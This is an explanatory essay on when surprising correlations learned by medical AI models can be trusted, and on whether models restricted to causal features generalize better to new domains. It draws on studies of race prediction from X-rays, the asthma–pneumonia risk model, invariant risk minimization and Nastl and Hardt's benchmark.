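A meta-analysis from July 2026, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, found that direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells predicts worse outcomes in colorectal cancer. All the studies it combined were retrospective, so nobody has yet shown that the feature works when doctors use it to make decisions. Still, of the correlations in this group, it is the closest to ordinary medical knowledge. Pathologists had mostly overlooked it rather than rejected it, and they now have a definition, a scoring method and the beginnings of a mechanism.

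### Recorded race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) write in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that many radiologists tacitly believed nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. An earlier version, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), gives details for three collections of chest X-rays, each covering 64,000 to 114,000 patients. The networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two.

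The researchers then looked for an explanation and ruled out the obvious ones. A model that used only age, sex, disease and body size had an AUROC of about 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, hardly affected the networks. When the researchers trained networks on X-rays with one of nine squares blacked out, it made almost no difference which square was missing. Networks could even predict race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

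Gichoya and colleagues argued that the networks were not relying on local differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because the networks worked at several hospitals and also when all the images came from a single hospital or type of machine. But a network that relied on X-ray settings could pass both tests, because technicians may use different settings for different patients on the same machine, and may do so in much the same way at every hospital.

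Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that acquisition settings do contribute to the prediction of race. Correcting for them also reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which a model misses disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological differences largely drive the prediction, based on comparing the X-rays that a network most confidently classified as White or Asian. This comparison can show how the two sets of images differ, but not how much each difference affected the network. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the signal comes from the settings.

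*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. With the same methods, predictions of race were less accurate and didn't generalize well. Doctors already knew that the heart changes with age and differs between the sexes, while the standard measurements hardly vary by race. Someone judging from known anatomy would therefore have correctly predicted which models would transfer, though the same kind of judgment would have been wrong for chest X-rays.

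Patients could be harmed if a model meant to detect disease uses race without anyone noticing. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. The new layer's AUROC for Black patients was 0.86. Like other probe results, this doesn't show that the network used race in its diagnoses.

### Asthma and pneumonia

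*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the United States trained models in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical method. But another program that produced readable rules from the same data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

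Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. Doctors also knew that this was because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than offset the added risk. Researchers decided against using a neural network to predict pneumonia patients' risk because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, they found the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for heart disease and chest pain.

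An accurate prediction can be dangerous. Suppose 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a 6% risk is correct, and will remain correct at any hospital that treats them the same way. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients will be among the first to leave, and their risk will rise to 20%.

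No test on past records, even records from many hospitals, would have revealed this problem. The doctors found it because one rule contradicted what they knew about asthma. The correlation was real, but their judgment that the rule made no sense was still useful because it led them to ask what else affected these patients' survival.

### Patterns that mean nothing to people

Changes to the pixels of a dog picture that are too faint for a person to notice can make a network classify it as a cat. Such altered pictures are known as adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the changes contain patterns that do help to distinguish cats from dogs. They called these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the right answer in ordinary pictures but a tiny alteration can reverse them. Many researchers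 had instead taken adversarial examples to mean that networks rely on meaningless quirks of their training data.

To test the idea, they altered every picture in a training set so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabeled it with the network's wrong answer. A picture that looked like a dog to any person might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled pictures. On a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the new network was right about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives about 95%.

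In a stricter version, every picture in a category received the same wrong label. All the dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every ordinary dog a cat. The new network still labeled about 44% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

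The test pictures came from the same collection as the originals, so the experiment shows that these patterns generalize in-distribution, but not that they would hold in photographs from another source. Attackers can also exploit them easily. When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures without these non-robust features, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

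*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) later narrowed the claim. It argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", use no pattern in the data and only exploit a defect in one particular network. A strange error may therefore come from a useful pattern that people can't see or from a defect in the network, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether the useful patterns are real properties of cats that human eyes miss or artifacts of the way a network processes pictures, much as a lens flare is an artifact of a camera. He points out that an artifact can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare reliably indicates a bright light nearby, even though it isn't an object in the scene. A photographer who understands lenses can use it as evidence,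 while someone who doesn't might report a glowing disc in the sky. Buckner therefore thinks scientists need a theory of the artifacts that deep networks produce, so that they know which ones to use and which to discard.

Buckner also cites experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did better than chance on most of the images. At least some of the patterns that fool networks are therefore less alien to people than the phrase "incomprehensible to humans" suggests.

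### What can take the place of a mechanism

Researchers accepted the medical correlations before anyone could fully explain them, mainly because the correlations held in patients the models had not seen. That evidence is stronger when the new patients differ more from the training patients. Poplin and colleagues' test groups were large but resembled the training patients, so the 252 photographs from Moorfields are a better test of whether such a network transfers. The trial of the heart network was stronger in another way, since nobody knew the right answers when the network made its predictions. The chest X-rays suggest that a model can succeed at several hospitals by relying on a practice the hospitals share.

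Showing that people can recognize the feature provides a different kind of support. Once two pathologists agree on which slides contain tumor cells touching fat, other researchers can look for the feature under their own microscopes without having to trust the network or know why the feature predicts survival.

How much evidence a hospital should want also depends on how it will use the prediction. If the heart network flags a patient by mistake, the patient wears a monitor for a few weeks, and monitoring corrects the error. Using the network this way can be reasonable without a mechanism. But a pneumonia patient wrongly rated as low-risk goes home without treatment, so the hospital needs to know whether the correlation will still hold when treatment changes.

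In Hill's terms, the asthma rule lacked coherence because it contradicted established medicine. Doctors knew of no finding that ruled out the retinal, heart and tumor signals, and once they saw the results, they could suggest anatomical reasons for them. These few cases fit the view that a contradiction with known facts is a much stronger warning than the lack of an explanation. The X-ray signal fits this view less well, since radiologists thought it close to impossible, but few had tested that assumption.

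These cases don't show how often implausible correlations hold, because both the successes and the radiology failures became famous for how they turned out. The same selection affects data-mined stock predictors. Rim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs*, come closer to a fair count. They tried to predict 47 facts about the body from 236,257 photographs of the retina and reported the failures too. For 37 of the 47, their networks explained no more than 14% of the variation between people in any outside test. Some of the better results were also weaker in outside tests. The networks explained 42% of the variation in height among people from the original sources but only 8% to 28% elsewhere, and they did worst in the European group.

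Some of those 37 failures are not failures to generalize, because the network couldn't make the prediction even in the population it was trained on. But they do show how unusual the result for sex was. For most of what Rim and colleagues tried, the retina revealed very little, so someone who had heard only about the success with sex might greatly overestimate what it can reveal about a patient.

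## Why should causal features transfer better, and when do they not?

A person's retina doesn't determine their sex, yet neural networks could predict sex from the retina in several countries. Many researchers nevertheless expect a model to transfer better if it relies on causes of the target. Their mathematical argument for this is sound but depends on strong assumptions. When one of these fails, a model that uses only the target's causes can do worse than one that also uses its effects.

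### Why a cause should be a stable guide

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with weather stations. Higher altitude causes lower temperatures. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so their overall statistics differ. But a station at 1,500 meters should have about the same average temperature in either country, because the same physics cools the air.

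Guessing altitude from temperature is less reliable. Suppose 80% of high stations and 10% of low ones are cold. In a country where half the stations are high, a cold station has an 89% chance of being high. Where only 10% are high, the chance is 47%. Altitude has the same effect on temperature in both countries, but a rule for guessing altitude that works in the first would often be wrong in the second.

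The principle of independent causal mechanisms generalizes from cases like this. It holds that each variable in a system comes from its direct causes through a mechanism of its own, and that changing one mechanism neither changes the others nor tells us anything about them. In symbols, the probability of a whole set of observations is a product with one factor per mechanism:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

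Schölkopf and colleagues add the hypothesis that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few of these factors.

For prediction, this leads to the invariance claim. Once we know all the direct causes of the target, the probability of each outcome stays the same when other parts of the system change, as long as those causes still produce the target in the same way. Whether this condition holds at a new hospital depends on the hospital and can't be inferred from the principle.

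### The worst-case guarantee

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, turned the invariance claim into a guarantee. Let S be a set of features whose relation to the target Y is the same in every domain, such as the complete set of its direct causes. Let f* be the rule that predicts the average value of Y given the features in S. Finally, let 𝒫 contain every possible domain in which Y has the same relation to S as it had in training. Then, apart from some technical conditions:

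f* ∈ argmin_f sup_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

The worst-case error of a rule f is its largest mean squared error across the domains. The formula means that no rule has a smaller worst-case error than f*.

If a rule also uses features outside S, those extra features are pure noise in some of the domains in 𝒫. The rule can at best match f* there, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of f*.

Causes qualify for the set S only if the model has all of them and the target's mechanism is the same in the new domain. Developers can check whether a relation was stable across their training domains, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that no training data can show it will hold in the next one. They believe no useful guarantee is possible without some assumption like this. The guarantee also covers arbitrarily large shifts, including those that make a useful symptom meaningless or reverse it,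 so a hospital that expects only mild changes may do better with a different rule.

S can include effects of the target as well as causes, because the method that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose looks for sets of features that were stable in training and picks the one that predicts best. They contrast it with invariant causal prediction, an earlier method for identifying causes. If all the training domains were identical, the earlier method would have no evidence about causes and would use no features, while theirs would use every feature.

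### A cause and an effect in competition

A small example shows how large a shift must be before the causal rule wins. Suppose

Y = X₁ + e and X₂ = gY + n

so that X₁ is a cause of the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. X₁ and the two noise terms, e and n, are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number g measures how strongly the target affects X₂, and in training g = 1.

A rule that uses only the cause predicts Y = X₁. Its error is e, so its mean squared error is 1 for any value of g. If the model can use both features, least squares gives the rule (X₁ + X₂)/2. In training, this rule's error is (e − n)/2, which has a mean square of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so adding the effect as a feature halves the mean squared error.

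Now suppose g changes but the model keeps its rule. Substituting X₂ = gX₁ + ge + n gives

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = [(1 − g)X₁ + (2 − g)e − n]/2

and since the three terms are independent with variance 1, the mean squared error is

[(1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + 1]/4

The last column of the table gives 1/(1 + g²), the lowest error possible after refitting the rule with data from the new domain.

| g in the new domain | Error using X₁ alone | Error using (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Error after refitting |
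|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The two rules perform equally well when g² − 3g + 1 = 0, which gives g ≈ 0.38 and g ≈ 2.62. The causal rule therefore performs better only if the effect falls below about 38% of its training strength or rises above about 2.6 times that strength. For moderate increases, the other rule performs better than it did in training.

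This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows g to take any value. If we knew that g would stay between 0.5 and 2.5, the rule that uses both features would never have an error above 0.875, so it would also have the lower worst-case error.

The causal rule doesn't always have the lower average error either. If g varies between domains with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, the two-feature rule has an average error of (1 + s²)/2, which is below 1 when s is below 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a similar result for rules fitted to several domains at once. When the strength of the effect varied around zero, leaving the effect out never gave a higher average error. When the strength varied around some other value, they could show this only if the variation was large enough.

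The refitted errors show that a feature can be informative in a domain where the old rule fails. At g = 3, X₂ predicts Y better than it did in training, and the model does badly only because it gives X₂ the wrong weight. A drop in performance at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that the model was relying on a feature that is uninformative there.

If the mechanism that produces the target changes, the two-feature rule can transfer better than the causal rule. If g is still 1 but Y becomes 3X₁ + e, the causal rule's error rises from 1 to 5, while the two-feature rule's error rises only to 1.5, because X₂ still depends on Y in the same way. Similarly, a symptom can still indicate a disease after people start catching it by a new route.

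### When the data leave out a cause

The bakery's 40-minute rule relied on a true cause but left out another, the oven's heat, so it failed when the heating element wore out.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyze this problem. Let C be the causes a model can observe and U the ones it can't. In domain d,

P_d(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, U) P_d(U | C) dU

The first factor under the integral is the target's mechanism, which is the same in every domain. The second is how common each value of the hidden cause is among cases with the same observed causes, which can vary. If it varies, the relation between the observed causes and the target can change even though the mechanism doesn't.

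In their running example, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, and the model can observe C₂ but not C₁. If C₁ averages μ in some domain, Y averages C₂ + μ for a given C₂. A rule fitted where μ was 0 will be off by μ on average there, even though C₂ is a true cause with an unchanged effect.

The model can also observe X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, which has no effect on Y but carries information about the hidden cause C₁. Suppose C₁, C₂ and the noise in X and Y are independent with variance 1, and we fit both rules where C₁ has mean μ = 0. The causal rule then has a mean squared error of 2 + μ², while the rule that adds X, (3C₂ + X)/2, has an error of 1.5 + μ²/4. At μ = 2 the errors are 6 and 2.5, so adding a feature that isn't a cause makes the model less sensitive to a change in a cause it can't observe.

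Using the proxy can also increase error. If extra noise with variance v affects X directly, the causal rule's error stays at 2, while the error of the rule that uses X becomes 1.5 + v/4, which is worse once v exceeds 2. The bakery faced both situations. The worn heating element changed a hidden cause, which showed in the crust, while the honey changed the crust directly.

Zuo and Wang propose choosing features separately for each new domain using the statistics of its inputs, which can be computed without labels. They tested the method on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather measurements as features and each day as a domain. Invariant causal prediction found no stable set of features in any of five rounds, so it predicted the same average for every hour and had a mean squared error of 47.4. Ordinary regression on all four features had an error of 35.1,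 and Zuo and Wang's method had 33.8. A model that adjusted every coefficient to the day's weather did best, at 30.4. On census data about income, their method improved on ordinary regression by less than 1%.

These results fit a wider pattern. Nastl and Hardt found that, across 16 prediction tasks, models limited to causal features did no better on new data than models that used all available features.

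The inputs alone can't always show which features will transfer better, however much data there is. In the running example, suppose the variance of X rises by 4. The extra variation could come from the hidden cause or from a disturbance to the proxy, and if the variables follow bell curves, C₂ and X look the same either way. The proxy rule's error is 2.5 in both cases, but the causal rule's error is 6 if the variation comes from the hidden cause and 2 if it comes from the proxy. A program given only the inputs therefore can't tell which rule to use, though a baker who knows whether the oven or the recipe changed can.

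### Why one domain's data can't identify the causes

The worst-case guarantee is useful only to someone who knows which features belong in S. Data from one domain usually can't settle this. In the example with X₁ and X₂, suppose all the variables follow bell curves. The training data then fit the true equations, but they fit these equally well:

Y = ⅔X₂ + e′ and X₁ = ½Y + n′

Here e′ has variance ⅔, n′ has variance ½, and X₂ causes the target, which causes X₁. Both versions give the same variances and correlations, so more training data wouldn't help tell them apart. A developer who believed the reversed version would keep X₂ and throw away X₁.

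Schölkopf and colleagues note that, for the same reason, data on storks and births alone can't show whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks or economic development affects both. Further assumptions can sometimes identify the causal direction. For example, if one variable is a curved function of the other plus independent noise, an equation of the same form usually won't fit in the opposite direction. Straight-line relations with bell-shaped noise are an exception, which is why the reversed equations work here.

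If g = 2 in a second domain, the best slope for predicting Y from X₁ alone is still 1, but the best slope for predicting Y from X₂ alone drops from ⅔ to 4/9. If we assume that Y arises in the same way in both domains, we can conclude from this difference that X₁ is the feature to keep.

### Training a model to look for stable relations

Comparing slopes works when someone has already listed the features. For photographs, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way for a network to find stable features by itself. In its hypothetical example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show cows in green pastures, compared with 90% from another. Developers usually mix such pictures together, which hides the variation in the link between cows and grass. Keeping them separate lets the training program look for evidence that has the same relation to the label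 in both countries.

Invariant risk minimization searches for a way of transforming the input so that a single final rule is the best possible one in every training domain at once. In the practical version, Φ is the network's prediction, R_d is its error in domain d, and training minimizes

Σ_d { R_d(Φ) + λ [dR_d(wΦ)/dw at w = 1]² }

The number w multiplies every prediction. If making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some domain, the derivative there isn't zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss. λ sets the size of the penalty.

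The derivative is zero for every g under the rule that uses X₁ alone. For (X₁ + X₂)/2 it is g(g − 1), so a training domain with g = 2 adds a penalty of 4λ. But this derivative is also zero at g = 0 and g = 1. If those were the only two training domains, neither rule would be penalized and both would have a total error of 2, so the method would not favor the causal rule. Adding a third domain with g = 2 would break the tie by penalizing only (X₁ + X₂)/2.

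Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on handwritten digits that they had colored red or green. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Color matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. An ordinary network was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with invariant risk minimization was right 70.8% of the time in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that saw the digits in gray, and so couldn't use color, got 73.0% in the test.

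That success depended on a single shortcut that varied in a simple way. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes cases with more shortcuts, assuming that each input mixes stable and unstable features and that developers have unlimited data from each domain. If the mixing is linear, invariant risk minimization finds the right rule when there are more training domains than dimensions of unstable features. With too few domains, it relies on unstable features, and a rule that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best stable rule. A network trained on data from two hospitals, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network was, would have enough domains only if the unstable features had a single dimension.

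The result is worse if the mixing isn't linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some rule behaves almost exactly like the best stable rule on the training domains and incurs almost no penalty, but acts like an ordinary model in any domain sufficiently unlike them. Its accuracy is close to zero where the unstable features' correlation with the label is reversed. The proof shows that the method does little to exclude this rule, not that training will find it.

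Similar methods have the same weakness. One of them, V-REx, penalizes differences in error between domains. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as more stable in practice. V-REx would break the tie between g = 0 and g = 1, because (X₁ + X₂)/2 has errors of 1.5 and 0.5 there. But it would also penalize the causal rule if Y were noisier in one domain than another.

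### Finding causal variables in pixels

An X-ray file contains brightness values, and no single pixel is a cause or effect of pneumonia in any useful sense. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables, such as the position of the heart or the amount of fluid in the lungs, and the causal relations between them. Schölkopf and colleagues write the problem as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where X is the image, the S's are the unknown causal variables and G is the unknown process that turns them into an image.

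Their example is a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Only two causal variables change, the positions of the finger and the cube, but thousands of pixels change. A description in which most events change only a few variables is therefore a good candidate for the causal one. A model that had learned such a description could keep most of it when one mechanism changed and relearn only the part for that mechanism.

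With pictures from a single domain, though, infinitely many sets of variables fit equally well. Suppose two hidden variables, such as one for a finger and one for a cube, are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curves. Researchers can't tell from the pictures which pair is real, even though a person could move the finger but couldn't directly move "finger plus cube". Pictures from before and after a change can distinguish the pairs, but which variables researchers can recover depends on which changes they have seen.

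The direction of cause and effect may depend on where the labels came from. Schölkopf's earlier work treated digit recognition as anticausal, but a fictional student in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper argues that most image recognition is causal because a person looks at the picture and then writes the label. The same X-ray could therefore be a cause of the target if the target is a radiologist's reading, but an effect if the target is a biopsy result. A reviewer would need to know how the hospital made its labels before judging whether a model uses causal features.

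### What a very robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a result in the opposite direction, that robustness implies causal knowledge. They consider an agent that observes part of a system, makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the system. Someone then alters the system, for example by fixing the value of one variable. The agent knows what the alteration was but can't practice under the new conditions. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own expected score.

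Suppose the agent has zero regret after every alteration of this type to any variable, and after every random mixture of alterations. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such systems, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the complete causal structure and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its maximum error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is sufficient for low regret.

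The proof finds the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose treating a patient beats waiting by an amount a after one alteration, and waiting beats treating by an amount b after another. We tell the agent that the first alteration happened with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, then raise p until the agent switches from waiting to treating. If it switches at p = 0.25, then 0.25a = 0.75b, so a is three times b. With enough switching points, we can solve for the probabilities in the causal model.

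Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Their proof covers only decisions, such as diagnoses, that don't affect the variables behind the score. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the proof to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

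Under the theorem, a model that can handle any change must have learned the real causes. This gives only limited support for judging models by their mechanisms, because no hospital test could show that a model is that robust. It would have to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. A model that passed tests at ten hospitals would have met only ten sets of conditions. Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to have learned some causal knowledge too, but the theorem doesn't establish how much a model must know to work at one more hospital.

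The theorem also concerns the actual causes, which may not be the ones people believe in. An agent would have had to represent the role of lice to make good decisions about typhus on emigrant ships no matter what anyone changed on board. The essayist whom Hill described would have found the idea that lice played a role ridiculous. The theorem also doesn't show that a model with a believable mechanism is robust, because a believable mechanism can be wrong or incomplete.

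Someone who inspected a robust agent might not recognize its causal knowledge. The theorem shows only that this knowledge is implicit in the agent's decisions under a very large set of alterations, not that the agent contains anything a person could read as a causal diagram. Richens and Everitt recovered causal models from decisions in simulations, but each simulated system had only two hidden variables, each with two possible values.

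A robust agent might also use features that aren't causes. In the example with X₁ and X₂, an agent that knew the value of g would predict (X₁ + gX₂)/(1 + g²). At g = 3, it would give the effect three times as much weight as the cause, and its error would be 0.1. A model that used only the cause would have ten times that error, but a reviewer who approved only models that use only causes would choose it over the agent.

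## Do models limited to causal features do better in practice?

A model that uses only the causes of its target is safer than one that uses every feature if the target's relations to the other features change enough between domains, and less accurate if they don't. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examined which is the case in real data by training about 42,000 models on 16 prediction tasks. Models limited to causal features did not perform best on any task.

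### Sorting the features

In each task, a model predicts something about each row of a table, such as whether a person has diabetes or is unemployed, or whether a patient in intensive care will die in the hospital. Each table covers several domains, so researchers can train a model in some and test it in another. Nastl and Hardt decided which features were causes by reading the research on each subject and consulting a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. Their "arguably causal" group also includes features that may both affect the target and be affected by it, and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. They were equally strict about calling a feature anticausal.

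In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups and the table has 25 features. Four counted as causal: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Another 13, including obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking, were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people live and insulin can make them gain weight. Six were anticausal. Five were conditions that diabetes makes more likely, such as high blood pressure and stroke, and the sixth was health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy. The other two features fit none of these categories.

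For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before), several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to cope with distribution shift. They also tried causal methods, such as invariant risk minimization, in the eight tasks with enough training domains. They tuned every method on data from the training domains and measured its accuracy in the new domain.

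In all 16 tasks, allowing for margins of error, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original domain and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more between domains for the causal models than for the models with every feature. It fell less only in the hospital mortality task, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

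Five tasks had anticausal features. Models that used only these features did no better in the training domain than always giving the more common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But in all five tasks, adding the anticausal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new domain.

The causal methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Programs that try to discover causes from data rarely found any, and one identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Hardly any outperformed the full set, and all that did were for predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding, even though it is about as clear a cause as any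 in the study.

On the income task, the models' accuracy in the new domain varied by roughly 20 percentage points. On the diabetes task, all the results were within about one point of each other, including those of a model that always gave the same answer, so that task is weak evidence either way.

### What the labels measured

The labels were expert judgments, so the causal features could have done poorly either because causes don't transfer better or because Nastl and Hardt misidentified the causes. They checked for single mistakes by removing or adding one feature at a time, which made no difference outside the student task. That check would not catch a systematic error that affected many labels at once.

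The strict label is also a poor measure of plausibility. A doctor asked how a model might predict diabetes would probably mention obesity before marital status, but of the two, only marital status met the strict standard. The doctor would also find high blood pressure plausible, as an effect of the disease. Of the 25 features, 23 had a plausible causal connection to diabetes in one direction or the other. For this task at least, the study therefore compared a few near-certain causes with a larger set of mostly plausible features, while a reviewer would rather know how plausible features compare with implausible ones.

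The models that used every feature were also more accurate on the kind of data they were trained on. The results therefore show how much accuracy would be lost by excluding non-causal features, but they aren't evidence about whether plausibility is a good way to choose between two models with the same score.

### Causes with unstable relations

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt using charts from Nastl and Hardt's own appendix, which show how much each feature's relation to the target shifted between domains. They looked at three tasks where using every feature had the largest advantage: income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features with the largest shifts were labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task and age in the coverage task. Many features outside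 the causal groups hardly shifted.

Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or hidden causes were distorting the relations, and that in both cases the study didn't meet the conditions under which causal features should predict better. Nastl and Hardt's discussion suggests a third possibility, that causal effects differ from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

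To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, a and b are fixed weights, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test, the model with every feature did better. With s at −1, which reverses the non-causal relations, the model that used only x did better.

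Suppose b·r and the noise each have variance 1 and are independent of x and of each other. The mean squared error is then 1 + s² for the causal rule and 1 + (1 − s)² for the rule that uses every feature. At s = 1, the causal rule's error is 2 and the other rule's is 1. At s = −1, they are 2 and 5. The errors are equal at s = ½, so the causal rule has the lower error once the other relations lose more than half of their training strength.

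The simulation is better evidence for choosing stable features than for choosing causal ones. Because x and r play the same role in the equation, a model would have done better without x if the weight on x had reversed instead.

The reply doesn't overturn Nastl and Hardt's practical conclusion that, on these tasks, discarding features experts didn't consider causes gained nothing and usually reduced accuracy. They never claimed to refute the theory, only that data like these are unlikely to meet its assumptions. The reply does weaken any broader claim that causal knowledge can't help a model generalize. It also casts doubt on plausibility judgments. If Machlanski and colleagues read the charts correctly, even people who had studied the research labeled many features with unstable relations "causal" and withheld the label from many with stable ones. The three tasks may exaggerate how often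 this happens, since Machlanski and colleagues chose them for their large gaps.

### Why the other features helped

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weaker performance of models limited to causal features to hidden causes that differ between domains and that other features can partly reveal. In one of the paper's simulations, the target rises with a feature inside every domain but falls with it across the pooled data, because a hidden factor pushes the two in opposite directions. Ordinary regression wrongly learned the falling relation, and so did methods designed to find stable relations. Predictions in new domains improved when the model also had a feature that carried information about the hidden factor.

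They then took eight of the tasks in Nastl and Hardt's study and enlarged the set of features in steps, starting with the causal features, then adding the arguably causal ones, then all the rest. The table gives average percent accuracy in the new domains. Group DRO trains a model to do as well as possible in the training domain where it does worst.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
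| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Adding the arguably causal features raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Adding the rest changed it by between −1.2 and +1.9 points, and three of the five methods did slightly worse. With these remaining features, the neural network gained 1.7 points in the training domain and lost half a point in other domains, as we would expect if some of them were shortcuts. These averages come from randomly chosen training settings, without the careful tuning in Nastl and Hardt's study, so differences of a point or less may mean little. Still, they suggest that most of the accuracy lost to a causal veto comes from excluding doubtful causes. A reviewer who rejected only features with no believable influence on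 the target would lose much less accuracy.

To find out what the added features contributed, Reddy and colleagues devised a measure called sign consistency. It is how often, when a larger set of features raises accuracy, another quantity moves in the direction that should help according to their theory. One such quantity is concept shift, which is how much information the domain adds about the target once we know the features. It fell in 89% to 94% of the cases where accuracy rose. Another is how much information the features provide about the target within each domain, which rose in 89% of these cases for boosted trees and 64% to 78% for the other methods.

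So the extra features usually made the relation to the target more stable, the opposite of what a reviewer worried about shortcuts would have expected. This association across a small number of tasks doesn't establish that hidden causes were responsible. Differences between states' eligibility rules for food stamps would also produce concept shift. In a later paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026), Reddy's group argues that boosted trees do well on such data because they implicitly sort cases into suitable environments, without needing environment labels.

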